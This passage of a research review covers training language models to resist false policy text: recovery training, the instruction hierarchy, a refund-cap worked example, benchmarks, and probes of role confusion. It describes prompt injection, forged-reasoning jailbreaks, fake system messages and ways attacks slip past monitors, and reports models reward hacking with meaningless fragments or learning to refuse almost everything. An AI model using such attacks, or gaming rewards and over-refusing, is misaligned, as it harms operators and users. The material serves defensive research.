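The errors in this experiment never changed, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the case for using a model's own errors. At first, the model's own errors were the most disruptive of the three kinds. By the last 200 of 1,200 training steps, they lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the outside model's errors. The model had apparently outgrown its old mistakes, which is the problem *Self-ReSET*'s buffer is meant to solve. *Self-ReSET*'s advantage may therefore come more from using recent mistakes than from using the model's own. Neither study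 tests this by comparing a constantly updated buffer with equally recent errors from another model.

### The guard's blind spots

*Self-ReSET* can only store the mistakes that its guard detects. The researchers checked the guard on 2,935 partial traces from WildJailbreak, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. When the guard flagged a trace as unsafe, GPT-4o agreed 94.2% of the time. Overall accuracy was only 65.7%, because the guard missed 904 unsafe traces.

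The researchers conclude that the guard "rarely produces false alarms," but the high agreement is partly due to the sample. The reported figures imply that about 88% of the traces were unsafe, so a guard that flagged traces at random would have been right about 88% of the time. The guard flagged 104 of the roughly 340 safe traces, or about 30%, and detected about 65% of the unsafe ones.

Missed traces are probably a greater problem than false alarms. A false alarm starts the model from a safe opening, which RECAP's experiments suggest teaches it little, but the buffer soon discards that opening. If the guard consistently misses a type of unsafe reasoning, that type never enters the buffer. The model can still learn to avoid it in ordinary rollouts, where the final answer determines the reward, but it gets no extra practice at recovering from it.

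A related guard from the Qwen3Guard family also assigns the rewards, so the two guards could make the same errors. The tests use Llama-Guard and GPT-4o instead, so these errors don't automatically inflate the scores. *Self-ReSET* acknowledges that detectors adapted to the model's own unsafe reasoning might work better.

### Learning to recover from corrupted mathematics

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to correctness with GASP (Guided Adversarial Self-Play), in which one model plays two roles. The agent solves mathematics problems, and the polluter tries to mislead it. Training uses only problems that the original model solved in all four attempts, so a later failure is more likely to come from the polluter's interference than from a lack of ability.

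For each problem, the agent writes a correct solution. The researchers keep the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the reasoning, and the polluter rewrites roughly the next tenth in the same style but with an error, such as a changed number. The agent then continues from there. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct, and otherwise the polluter does. Training alternates between the agent and the polluter, with five updates each.

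Early in training, the model almost never recovers, so most groups contain only failures and provide no training signal. GASP shows the model both the correct passage and the corrupted one and asks it for a short repair. Training then makes that repair more likely when the model sees only the corrupted version, which produces the first successes that reinforcement learning needs.

The model recovered much more often when its training included repairs. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems that it could solve without interference, using corruptions written by GPT-5. The original model recovered in 14.7% of cases. Training raised this to 44.4% without repairs, 66.9% with repairs written by GPT-5, and 98.7% with the model's own repairs. Accuracy on uncorrupted problems also rose, from 84.9% to 93.7%.

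Li and colleagues show mathematically that, other things being equal, imitating a repair helps more if the model already assigns it a fairly high probability, and GPT-5's repairs were less likely under the model than its own. *ThinkSafe* makes a similar case for self-written safety traces. This argument applies to text that the model learns to write, but a starting point is only context, which the model never learns to reproduce. A mistake can therefore be a useful starting point even if the model would not have made it.

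The polluter's quality also affects recovery. Qwen3-8B recovered in 7.2% of cases before training and 85.7% after GASP on the full set of problems, including those it could not reliably solve. Training the agent but not the polluter raised recovery to only 40.2%. With GPT-5 as the polluter, also untrained for the role, recovery reached 83.0%. A strong polluter was therefore nearly as effective as one that adapted to the agent.

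## Training models to give user-supplied policy text no authority

Recovery training offers little protection against a false policy because it does not teach a model whose rules to follow. Researchers approach this problem through the instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by their authority over the model.

### How the ranking works

Eric Wallace and five colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in April 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the original order as system message, user message and tool output, from most to least trusted. OpenAI has since added a level for developers, who build products on its models:

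system > developer > user > tool

The hierarchy does not tell a model to ignore everything at the lower levels. Willison, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, summarizes the 2024 paper's reason: some instructions in untrusted text are harmless, and refusing them may give users a worse experience. The model instead compares each one with the instructions above it. Guo and colleagues write this as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, starting from the top:

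Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A lower level can therefore narrow the choice that the higher levels leave open, but it cannot reopen what they have ruled out.

When two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. This rule is sensible when a user changes their mind, but it also explains why an attacker might present a false policy as an update. If the model mistakes the user's text for a system-level rule, the false policy has the same rank as the real one and takes precedence because it came later.

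### Policy text that is not an instruction

A model can encounter the same policy text in three situations. If the policy is in the system message, it is binding. If a user pastes it in and asks for a summary or critique, it is only material to work on. It is still only material if the user claims that it replaces the real rules. The model therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether to follow the policy. It also needs to know who supplied the text and what someone with authority has asked the model to do with it.

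Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, express this by giving every message an instruction component and a data component, both of which depend on the rest of the conversation. In their example, a company's system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and an outsider emails to ask for a release date. The email is only data if the user asks for a summary of new emails, but it also carries an instruction to answer the question if the user asks the model to respond to them.

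In the second version, the user has delegated some authority to the people who write the emails. A higher-ranked message can make another source binding, but nobody can delegate more authority than they have. The user can tell the model to answer the outsider, but the system message still prevents it from revealing the release date. For the same reason, a user cannot turn a document into system policy by telling the model to treat it that way.

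OpenAI applies similar principles in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has a level of authority. The April 2025 version puts platform rules at the top, where neither developers nor users can override them (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists untrusted data, which the model ignores by default, at the bottom. Because this is only a default, it leaves room for delegation.

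OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports an updated ranking and new guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. But evidence of what someone wants does not give them authority. A pasted refund policy, for example, may show that a customer wants a full refund without entitling them to one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

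### A refund example

Suppose a shop uses a model to handle refunds, and the system message caps them at $50. A customer pastes in an "updated policy" that removes the cap. The table shows this as a training case, next to a matched case in which the shop has given authority to the customer's text.

| | Without delegation | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Refund at most $50 per order and forward larger claims to staff. | Refund at most $50 per order and forward larger claims to staff. For this trade account, the refund terms that the customer submits replace the cap. |
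| Customer's message | A request for a full refund on a broken $120 kettle, with an "updated policy" that removes the cap | The same message |
| Correct action | Refund $50 and forward the claim | Refund $120 |

Without delegation, the system message allows refunds from $0 to $50. The customer's text calls for $120, which is outside that range, so the $50 cap still applies. If the customer had asked for only $30, the model could have agreed. The model should also judge each instruction separately. If the customer wants the reply in Spanish, the model should write in Spanish even though it rejects the new policy.

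A short program can grade the case by checking the amount refunded and whether the model forwarded the claim. Four possible responses to the case without delegation would receive these rewards:

| Reasoning in the trace | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cap is in the shop's system message. The new policy came from the customer, who cannot change the cap. | Refunds $50 and forwards the claim | 1 |
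| The pasted policy is newer than the cap, so it applies. | Refunds $120 | 0 |
| The customer pasted in a policy, so this must be fraud. | Refunds nothing | 0 |
| The pasted policy is valid, but $50 seems fair for now and staff can consider the rest. | Refunds $50 and forwards the claim | 1 |

Only the reasoning in the top row is acceptable, but the bottom row gets the same rewards because the program doesn't check the trace. If these four responses formed a group in reinforcement learning, their rewards would have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The two successes would each have an advantage of +1 and the two failures −1, so the update would reinforce the flawed reasoning in the successful response as strongly as the sound reasoning.

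The matched case makes such accidental successes less rewarding. A model that rejects every pasted policy, or that always pays $50, earns 1 without delegation and 0 with it. A model that accepts every pasted policy earns the reverse. Only a model that checks what the system message permits can reliably earn both rewards. In a further case, the customer could ask what a pasted policy means, and the model would be rewarded for explaining it clearly while leaving the cap in place.

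Delegation carries a risk because a trade customer could submit forged terms, and the model would be correctly following its instructions if it applied them. The shop would be safer if it told the model to look up the terms in the shop's own records.

### Learning the hierarchy from ordinary conflicts

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models on paired prompts of this general kind, but with formatting rules instead of refund caps. They released the method in November 2025 and later extended it to newer models. It works as follows:

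1. The researchers took 7,192 examples from an existing dataset for instruction following. Each has a system message with a constraint, such as answering only "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a user message with a task.
2. They left half of the examples unchanged, so that the two messages were aligned. For the other half, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user message to introduce a subtle conflict while keeping its purpose. For example, it might add a request for a detailed review, which is incompatible with a one-word answer.
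3. They added a hint to the system message. It asks the model to think about how the two messages relate and to give the system message precedence in a conflict.
4. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, each with a reasoning trace and an answer.
5. A program checked whether the answer satisfied the constraint in the system message. Its score was the reward in group-based reinforcement learning of the kind that DeepSeek also used for R1.

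The rewriting changed only the user message, so the program that checked the original constraint could grade both halves of the dataset, called VerIH. Claude reviewed a sample of 500 rewritten examples and found the intended conflict in 87.5% of them.

The training data contained no safety examples. To test whether the skill transfers, Zheng and colleagues put general safety rules in the system message and gave the model harmful requests, which conflict with those rules. The table compares each model before and after training, with the same hint and safety rules in both cases. The conflict scores come from IHEval, a benchmark for the instruction hierarchy. All figures are percentages.

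| Model | Conflicts resolved correctly, before | Conflicts resolved correctly, after | Attack success on WildJailbreak, before | Attack success on WildJailbreak, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 91.0 | 92.5 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

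Learning to resolve conflicts between formatting instructions thus made every model safer, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests they answered fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that safety is a special case of instruction conflict. The transfer was limited, however, since attacks still succeeded 24% to 71% of the time.

The safety rules and the hint also account for some of the improvement. With neither in the system message, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 86.7%. Adding the rules lowered it to 70.5%, adding the hint as well lowered it to 64.1%, and training lowered it to 41.3%, so prompting and training each contributed about half of the improvement. For Qwen3-14B, Zheng and colleagues report that training lowered the rate by 27.6 points, but their comparison leaves out the hint, and the reduction is 17.8 points with it included. The largest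 model's result is more puzzling, because adding the rules and the hint raised its attack success rate from 29.7% to 38.2%. After training, its rate was only about six points lower than it had been with no written rules.

The conflicting examples were important because training on aligned examples alone can make a model better at following instructions without teaching it whose instructions to follow. Zheng and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B on the same number of examples, all of them aligned. It resolved only 54.0% of the IHEval conflicts correctly, and its attack success rate was 58.0%.

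Reasoning during training was also important. When Qwen3-14B was trained without it, the attack success rate fell to 0.15%, but the model answered only 12.8% of harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to refuse almost everything. After training with reasoning, Qwen3-8B discussed how the system and user messages relate in 91.5% of its traces on IHEval's conflicts, up from 68.1% with the hint alone.

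Supervised fine-tuning taught the hierarchy about as well as reinforcement learning but lowered math performance. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 60,000 traces from a larger model, using three variants of the procedure. The resulting models resolved 62.4% to 66.4% of the conflicts correctly, compared with 63.5% for reinforcement learning. Their scores on a mathematics test fell from 93.4% to between 75.8% and 85.8%, while the reinforcement learning model scored 94.2%.

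The reward checks whether the response meets the constraint in the system message, but not whether it does the task in the user's message. When Zheng and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning without reasoning, the model exploited this by writing meaningless fragments in the required format. In the aligned examples, the model should follow the user, but the reward doesn't check that it does. None of the examples matches the refund case with delegation, where the user's text legitimately changes the rule.

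### Training against an active attacker

A user who asks for a longer answer than the system message allows is not trying to defeat that message. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI added deliberate attempts to do so in IH-Challenge, a dataset released in March 2026. The 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with three levels of authority and used language models as judges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. IH-Challenge has four levels and uses short programs to grade answers.

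OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives three reasons for the new design. A model may fail a complicated task even if it understands the hierarchy, so the tasks are simple. Judges make mistakes, so a program must be able to check the answers. Models also find shortcuts such as refusing everything, so the dataset includes tasks on which refusing gets no reward.

Each task starts with a higher-level instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only valid JSON, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. During training, a second model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, receives the result, and revises the message until it stops or uses up its budget. The attacker never changes, but its attacks become harder as the trained model improves, because it develops each one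 against the latest version.

Some of the tasks resemble the refund case with delegation. In one, the system message includes a password and a note that it is not confidential. The user's request is made to look forbidden, but the model should fulfill it. Training without these tasks raised robustness to conflicts slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the average score on tests of over-refusal from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety-related requests from 77.3% to 61.3%.

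Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on the full dataset and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The table shows some of the scores as percentages, where higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System–user conflicts written by human testers | 84 | 95 |
| Developer–user conflicts written by human testers | 83 | 95 |
| System–developer conflicts written by human testers | 86 | 86 |
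| OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in tool output | 44 | 100 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security benchmark | 88 | 91 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |

Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Safety also improved, although the training tasks did not include the usual harmful requests. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness. Together with the results on VerIH, this is good evidence that a model can learn the hierarchy on simple tasks and apply it to a written safety policy. The training did modestly reduce the quality of ordinary chat.

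The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they averaged 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini and 52 against GPT-5-Mini-R. When GPT-5-Mini-R also checked its own answers for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. An automated attacker that trained against a fixed copy of GPT-5-Mini-R rarely succeeded at first but improved steadily, so the scores on fixed tests overstate the protection against a persistent opponent.

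### Three points of failure

A wrong answer does not reveal why the model ignored the hierarchy. In June 2026, Kariyappa and Suh divided the process into three stages and assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. The refund example illustrates all of them:

- **Identifying the instructions.** The trace never mentions the $50 cap, perhaps because a long conversation separates it from the customer's request.
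- **Resolving the conflict.** The trace mentions both the cap and the pasted policy but chooses the wrong one. This includes mistaking who wrote an instruction, which is how a false policy would normally succeed.
- **Carrying out the resolution.** The trace correctly concludes that the cap applies, but the model refunds $120 anyway.

Kariyappa and Suh tested three reasoning models on conflicts from IHEval, inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request. Longer conversations generally led to more failures, especially on formatting rules. In shorter conversations, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B mostly resolved the conflicts wrongly. As conversations grew longer, it increasingly failed to identify the instruction in the system message.

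Safety conflicts, in which users tried to extract protected text or override a restriction, produced different failures. Qwen3.6-35B usually recognized the relevant instructions but prioritized the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reached the right conclusion but failed to act on it. In one case, the system message prohibited revealing an access code, and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its trace that the answer must not contain the access code, but included it in the pseudocode.

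The diagnosis matters for training because each failure needs a different remedy. More practice at ranking sources will not help a model that has lost track of the cap, or one that does not act on its own correct conclusion. The diagnosis assumes that the trace is a useful record of what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as evidence, not as a complete account of the model's computation.

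They then tried two repairs that require no training. An input monitor runs a second copy of the model, which checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction while the first copy starts its answer. If the second copy finds a conflict, the first starts again with a warning. An output monitor checks the model's draft for violations and has the model rewrite it if necessary. Both rely on models often being better at detecting a conflict than at acting correctly on it. In one test, the system message told Google's Gemma 4 to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. After eight intervening exchanges, the model never obeyed the system message, but when asked directly, it still detected the conflict almost every time.

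The output monitor reduced failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The results against PAIR, the automated attack that keeps revising its prompts, were weaker. For Gemma 4, the input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% and the output monitor reduced them by 49%. For GPT-5.3, the reductions were 45% and 30%. Neither monitor helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much. The input monitor had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, so detecting a conflict was often not enough to make the model handle it correctly. In many of the successful attacks, the output monitor wrongly accepted the draft as compliant.

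The monitors also increased the median response time on requests without a conflict, by 17% for the input monitor and 48% for the output monitor.

### Scores on IH-Benchmark

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations in July 2026. It has 2,323 conflicts, some between the system message and the user and others between the user and text returned by a tool. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranked requirement. The table gives the pass rates of eight of the models. The last column covers system-level restrictions on tool use, such as a refund cap or a limit on which targets the model may act on.

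| Model | System against user | User against tool | Restrictions on tool use set by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 95.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 74.9 |
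| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 91.5 |

The best models tested had nearly solved these tests by mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. But a model can respect one part of the hierarchy more reliably than another. Grok 4.20 followed the system message over the user in 92.7% of cases, but the user over a tool in only 61.2%. A company that tests its model only against users who contradict its rules could therefore miss a serious weakness if the model also reads web pages or emails.

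The wording of the system message also made a large difference. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, the models passed 78.3% of the time when the system message stated the rule plainly, and 93.2% when it used stronger wording that included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. This suggests that a shop could get some protection just by adding that nothing a customer writes can change the cap. The pass rate fell to 85.0% when the system message also required a scripted refusal, but that score is not directly comparable because the model had to give the refusal as well as obey the rule.

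### Direct tests of false policy text

Most of this evidence concerns general conflicts between instructions. Zheng and colleagues trained on contradictory requests and tested on collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, but did not score false policies separately. Kariyappa and Suh used formatting conflicts and attempts to extract or override protected instructions. Users in IH-Benchmark ask for the forbidden thing directly or indirectly but do not paste in new rules. Some of the benchmark's tool outputs are formatted so that an instruction appears to be outside the tool's text, which tests forged boundaries between sources but not false policies from users.

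Guo and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. One of their held-out attacks, Impersonation, inserts a fake system message that grants authority to the attacker. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted it substantially better than GPT-5-Mini, so the training helped against at least one form of forged authority that it had not included. But Impersonation fakes the source of the rules, and a user who openly pastes in a document and describes it as the company's new safety policy poses a somewhat different problem. The model may correctly identify the text as the user's and still accept the claim that it is company policy, and better recognition of role labels would not correct that mistake.

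These studies also put the real rule in the conversation, where the model can compare it with the user's text. A model trained with deliberative alignment usually has to recall its policy before it can notice that the user's text conflicts with it. Kariyappa and Suh's definition of the active instructions doesn't cover a recalled policy, because it includes only instructions in the conversation.

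A developer can avoid this by putting the safety policy in the system message. Zheng and colleagues also favor this approach because it lets the developer change the policy without retraining the model. But the safety gains on VerIH and IH-Challenge come from tests with the policy in the prompt, so they do not show that a model would keep following a policy learned in training when a user supplies a false one. A direct test would give the model the same false safety policy when the real policy is in the prompt, when the real policy is absent, and when a system message legitimately delegates authority to the user's text.

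## Whether models recognize who wrote a text

Ranking the sources of instructions protects a model only if it can tell which source it is reading. To reject a refund policy that a customer pasted in, for example, it has to recognize that the text is in the customer's message. Role labels mark the source, but they are only a few tokens in a long text that also contains other clues, such as writing style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested which clues models rely on and found that style usually outweighs the label. As a result, text that sounds like a trusted role gains that role's authority, which they call role confusion.

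### Reading the role from inside the model

Ye and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. In real conversations, reasoning carries the reasoning label and also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on them could learn either clue. The researchers separated the two as follows:

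1. They took 250 passages of ordinary text, such as web pages, that did not come from chatbot conversations.
2. They placed every passage under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant answer and tool.
3. They ran the model on all the versions and recorded the hidden states of the passage's tokens, leaving out the label itself.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from a hidden state.

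Because the passages are identical under every label, the classifier can learn only how the label changes the hidden states. For a token *t* with hidden state *h*ₜ, it calculates

P(*r* | *h*ₜ) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h*ₜ + *b*ᵣ) / Σ exp(*w*ₛ · *h*ₜ + *b*ₛ), summed over the five roles *s*

where *w* and *b* are the numbers it learned for each role. The score for "this is my own reasoning", which Ye and colleagues call CoTness, is the probability of the reasoning role:

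CoTness(*t*) = P(reasoning | *h*ₜ)

Userness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct labels and 83% with no labels. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning's CoTness was still 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

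A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models. Text written by users had an average Userness of 84% to 100% under the correct label and 76% to 88% under the tool label. The wrong label lowered the score by only 3 to 12 points, depending on the model.

### Style matters more than the argument

Ye and colleagues tested whether this confusion affects behavior by adding forged reasoning to StrongREJECT's harmful requests and giving them to six OpenAI models. The attack success rate was at most 4% for the requests alone. With the forgeries, it averaged about 60% and exceeded 80% for o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, all of which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment.

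The researchers then reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the style of a reasoning trace. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In another experiment, they kept the style but replaced the argument with an absurd one, such as a claim that the user's clothing made the request acceptable. Absurd arguments succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%).

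The results are consistent with the models mistaking the forgery for a conclusion they had already reached. If they had evaluated it as a stranger's argument, its quality should have mattered more than its style. Rewording could also lower attack success by making a text less forceful, but testing the changes separately supports the first explanation. Changing only the sentence structure reduced CoTness from 79% to 42% and attack success from 61% to 26%, while changing only the pronouns reduced them to just 75% and 58%.

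CoTness also predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts on GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate was 9% in the lowest-CoTness group and 90% in the highest. Half of these attempts used the original forgeries and half used the reworded ones, so part of the increase reflects the difference between the two versions.

An experiment with an agent avoids some of this problem. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages 1,000 times and varied only the text around it, which sometimes stated who had written the command. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the stated author. They estimated that an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

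### What a probe can and cannot show

Ye and colleagues conclude that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states. The probe results do not fully establish this, because the five probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose that a reasoning style adds 6 to the reasoning score, the user label adds 2 to the user score, and all the other scores are 0:

CoTness = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + 3) = 0.975

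Userness = e² / (e⁶ + e² + 3) = 0.018

Userness is only 2%, as in the tomato conversation, even though the label has changed the hidden state. Another classifier might easily detect that change. Training one on reasoning-style text under different labels would test this directly.

Models can also represent the role of a text without making full use of it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave two models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. They varied quotation marks independently so that punctuation would not reveal the command's role. Their probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.92 in both models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class scores higher than one of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The surrounding words, not a role label, established the command's role, so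 the result does not contradict Ye and colleagues' findings about labels.

Yu and colleagues then edited the hidden states to see whether the role information affected the model's actions. Let *d* be a vector of length 1 that points from the average state for "text to process" to the average state for "instruction". The edit takes the part of a state *h* that lies along *d* and replaces it with the same part of another prompt's state *h*\*:

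*h*′ = *h* + [(*h*\* − *h*) · *d*] *d*

A model processes text in successive layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, applying the edit at layers 8 to 16 never changed which of two tools the model chose, while applying it at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. The role was already readable at earlier layers than those where the edit began to work.

In simulated attacks on an agent, reducing the component of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states along the role direction lowered attack success only from 32.5% to 31.6%. Using a direction calculated from earlier successful and failed attacks lowered it to 19.5%. This shows that a probe can detect information that has little effect on what the model does next. It does not show that roles are irrelevant, because the role direction came from short, artificial prompts and may not suit long agent tasks.

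Independent evidence links role scores to successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probe to two newer models and measured how much injected text resembled system text. The AUROC for distinguishing successful attacks from harmless text was 0.82 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.80 for Gemma 4 26B, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. A score based on how far the model's attention moved from the real task to the injected text identified successful attacks better, at 0.95 and 0.89. But successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording and type. In the Gemma test, 234 of the 569 successful attacks were variants with an added claim of authority, which could itself raise the role score.

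### Recognizing the source or memorizing attacks

A model might resist an injected command because it recognizes that the source has no authority, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. The difference matters for training because a model that has memorized attacks may fail when the attacker changes the wording, while one that recognizes the source should still resist.

Most tests cannot separate these explanations because they put attacks only in user or tool text, as the training data does. A better test keeps the wording the same and changes the role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, using a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned on data modeled on OpenAI's original hierarchy work. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the system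 message, which has the authority to do so, or the user's message, which does not.

| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user message | Refusals with the sentence in the system message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.6 points |

The trained model was less sensitive to the source of the sentence than the original model was, and had apparently learned to refuse whenever it saw this kind of sentence. A test that placed the sentence only in user messages would not reveal this, because the trained model looked nearly perfect in that case.

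Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found other shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses that fine-tune models to separate instructions from data. They gave the models two harmless questions in a row. Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 90% when they came second, compared with 0.5% and 4% without the defense. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the model had learned to distrust whatever came later. Inserting one word common in attacks also increased refusals of harmless prompts.

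These experiments are good evidence that some defenses rely on memorized patterns. Ye and colleagues go further and attribute the resistance of current models in general to memorization. Their results show that models often fail to recognize who wrote a text, but such models might also refuse a command because it is harmful or unrelated to the task.

The evidence also covers few models. Ye and colleagues probed four open models and linked the scores to attack success in only one, GPT-OSS-20B. Wang and colleagues' experiment used an older model and a reconstruction of OpenAI's data. Newer hierarchy training may teach something more general, since GPT-5-Mini-R resisted fake system messages that its training had not included. Probing that model before and after training would help show whether it got better at recognizing sources or learned a broader set of suspicious patterns.

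Memorization has a particular disadvantage for reasoning models. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning would also have to distrust its own reasoning trace if it could not tell who wrote the text.

### Swapped tasks and position gaps

Wang and colleagues also looked for training data that would teach the distinction itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. In each example, the system message set a task, such as classifying a text. The user's message could be read as material for that task or as a new request, and the correct response always treated it as material.

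The model learned a shortcut here too. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output stayed largely the same, which suggests it was identifying instructions by the type of task. They added swapped examples to the training data so that the same task appeared sometimes as an instruction and sometimes as material.

This exposed another shortcut: the model now treated whatever text was closest to the beginning as authoritative. In one test, placing harmless general sentences before the main system instruction reduced the success rate from 100% to below 50%. Ye and colleagues' probes show a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Unlabeled text at the very start had a Systemness close to 100%, while a correctly labeled system message starting at token 100 averaged only 5%.

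Wang and colleagues' remedy changes the position number that a model receives with each token. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token normally has position *k* + 1. They changed it to

*k* + 1 + *d*

with *d* set to 256 or 512 in the main experiments, and kept the order within each message. The gap gives every user token a signal that doesn't depend on its wording. The table shows the percentage of attacks that Llama 3 8B resisted. The position gap and the trained role labels used the original examples, without the swapped ones.

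| Attack collection | No training | Original examples | With trained role labels | With a position gap | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

Varying the pairing of roles and tasks worked best, while making the role labels trainable barely helped. The position gap still helped when combined with the swapped examples, because it made the model less sensitive to sentences inserted before the main instruction. Accuracy on ordinary password checks changed little, from 98% without the gap to 96–97% with it.

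In all of these examples, the model should treat the user's text purely as data. None of them covers a case where that text has some authority, as in the refund example with delegation.

### Marking every token with its role

Other researchers add the role directly to the model's input. A model normally converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second, learned vector for the role:

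input = token embedding + role embedding

The same word therefore enters the model differently depending on whether it comes from the system, the user, external data or the model's own output. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds another set of learned role vectors for finer distinctions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role embeddings with special markers for five levels of authority. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount instead of adding a vector. An attacker who controls only the wording cannot change these signals, provided the application assigns the roles correctly. But the model's later layers must still learn to use these signals.

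Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, therefore combine role embeddings with a change to attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. The attention score between tokens *i* and *j* becomes

*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)/√*d*ₖ + B(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

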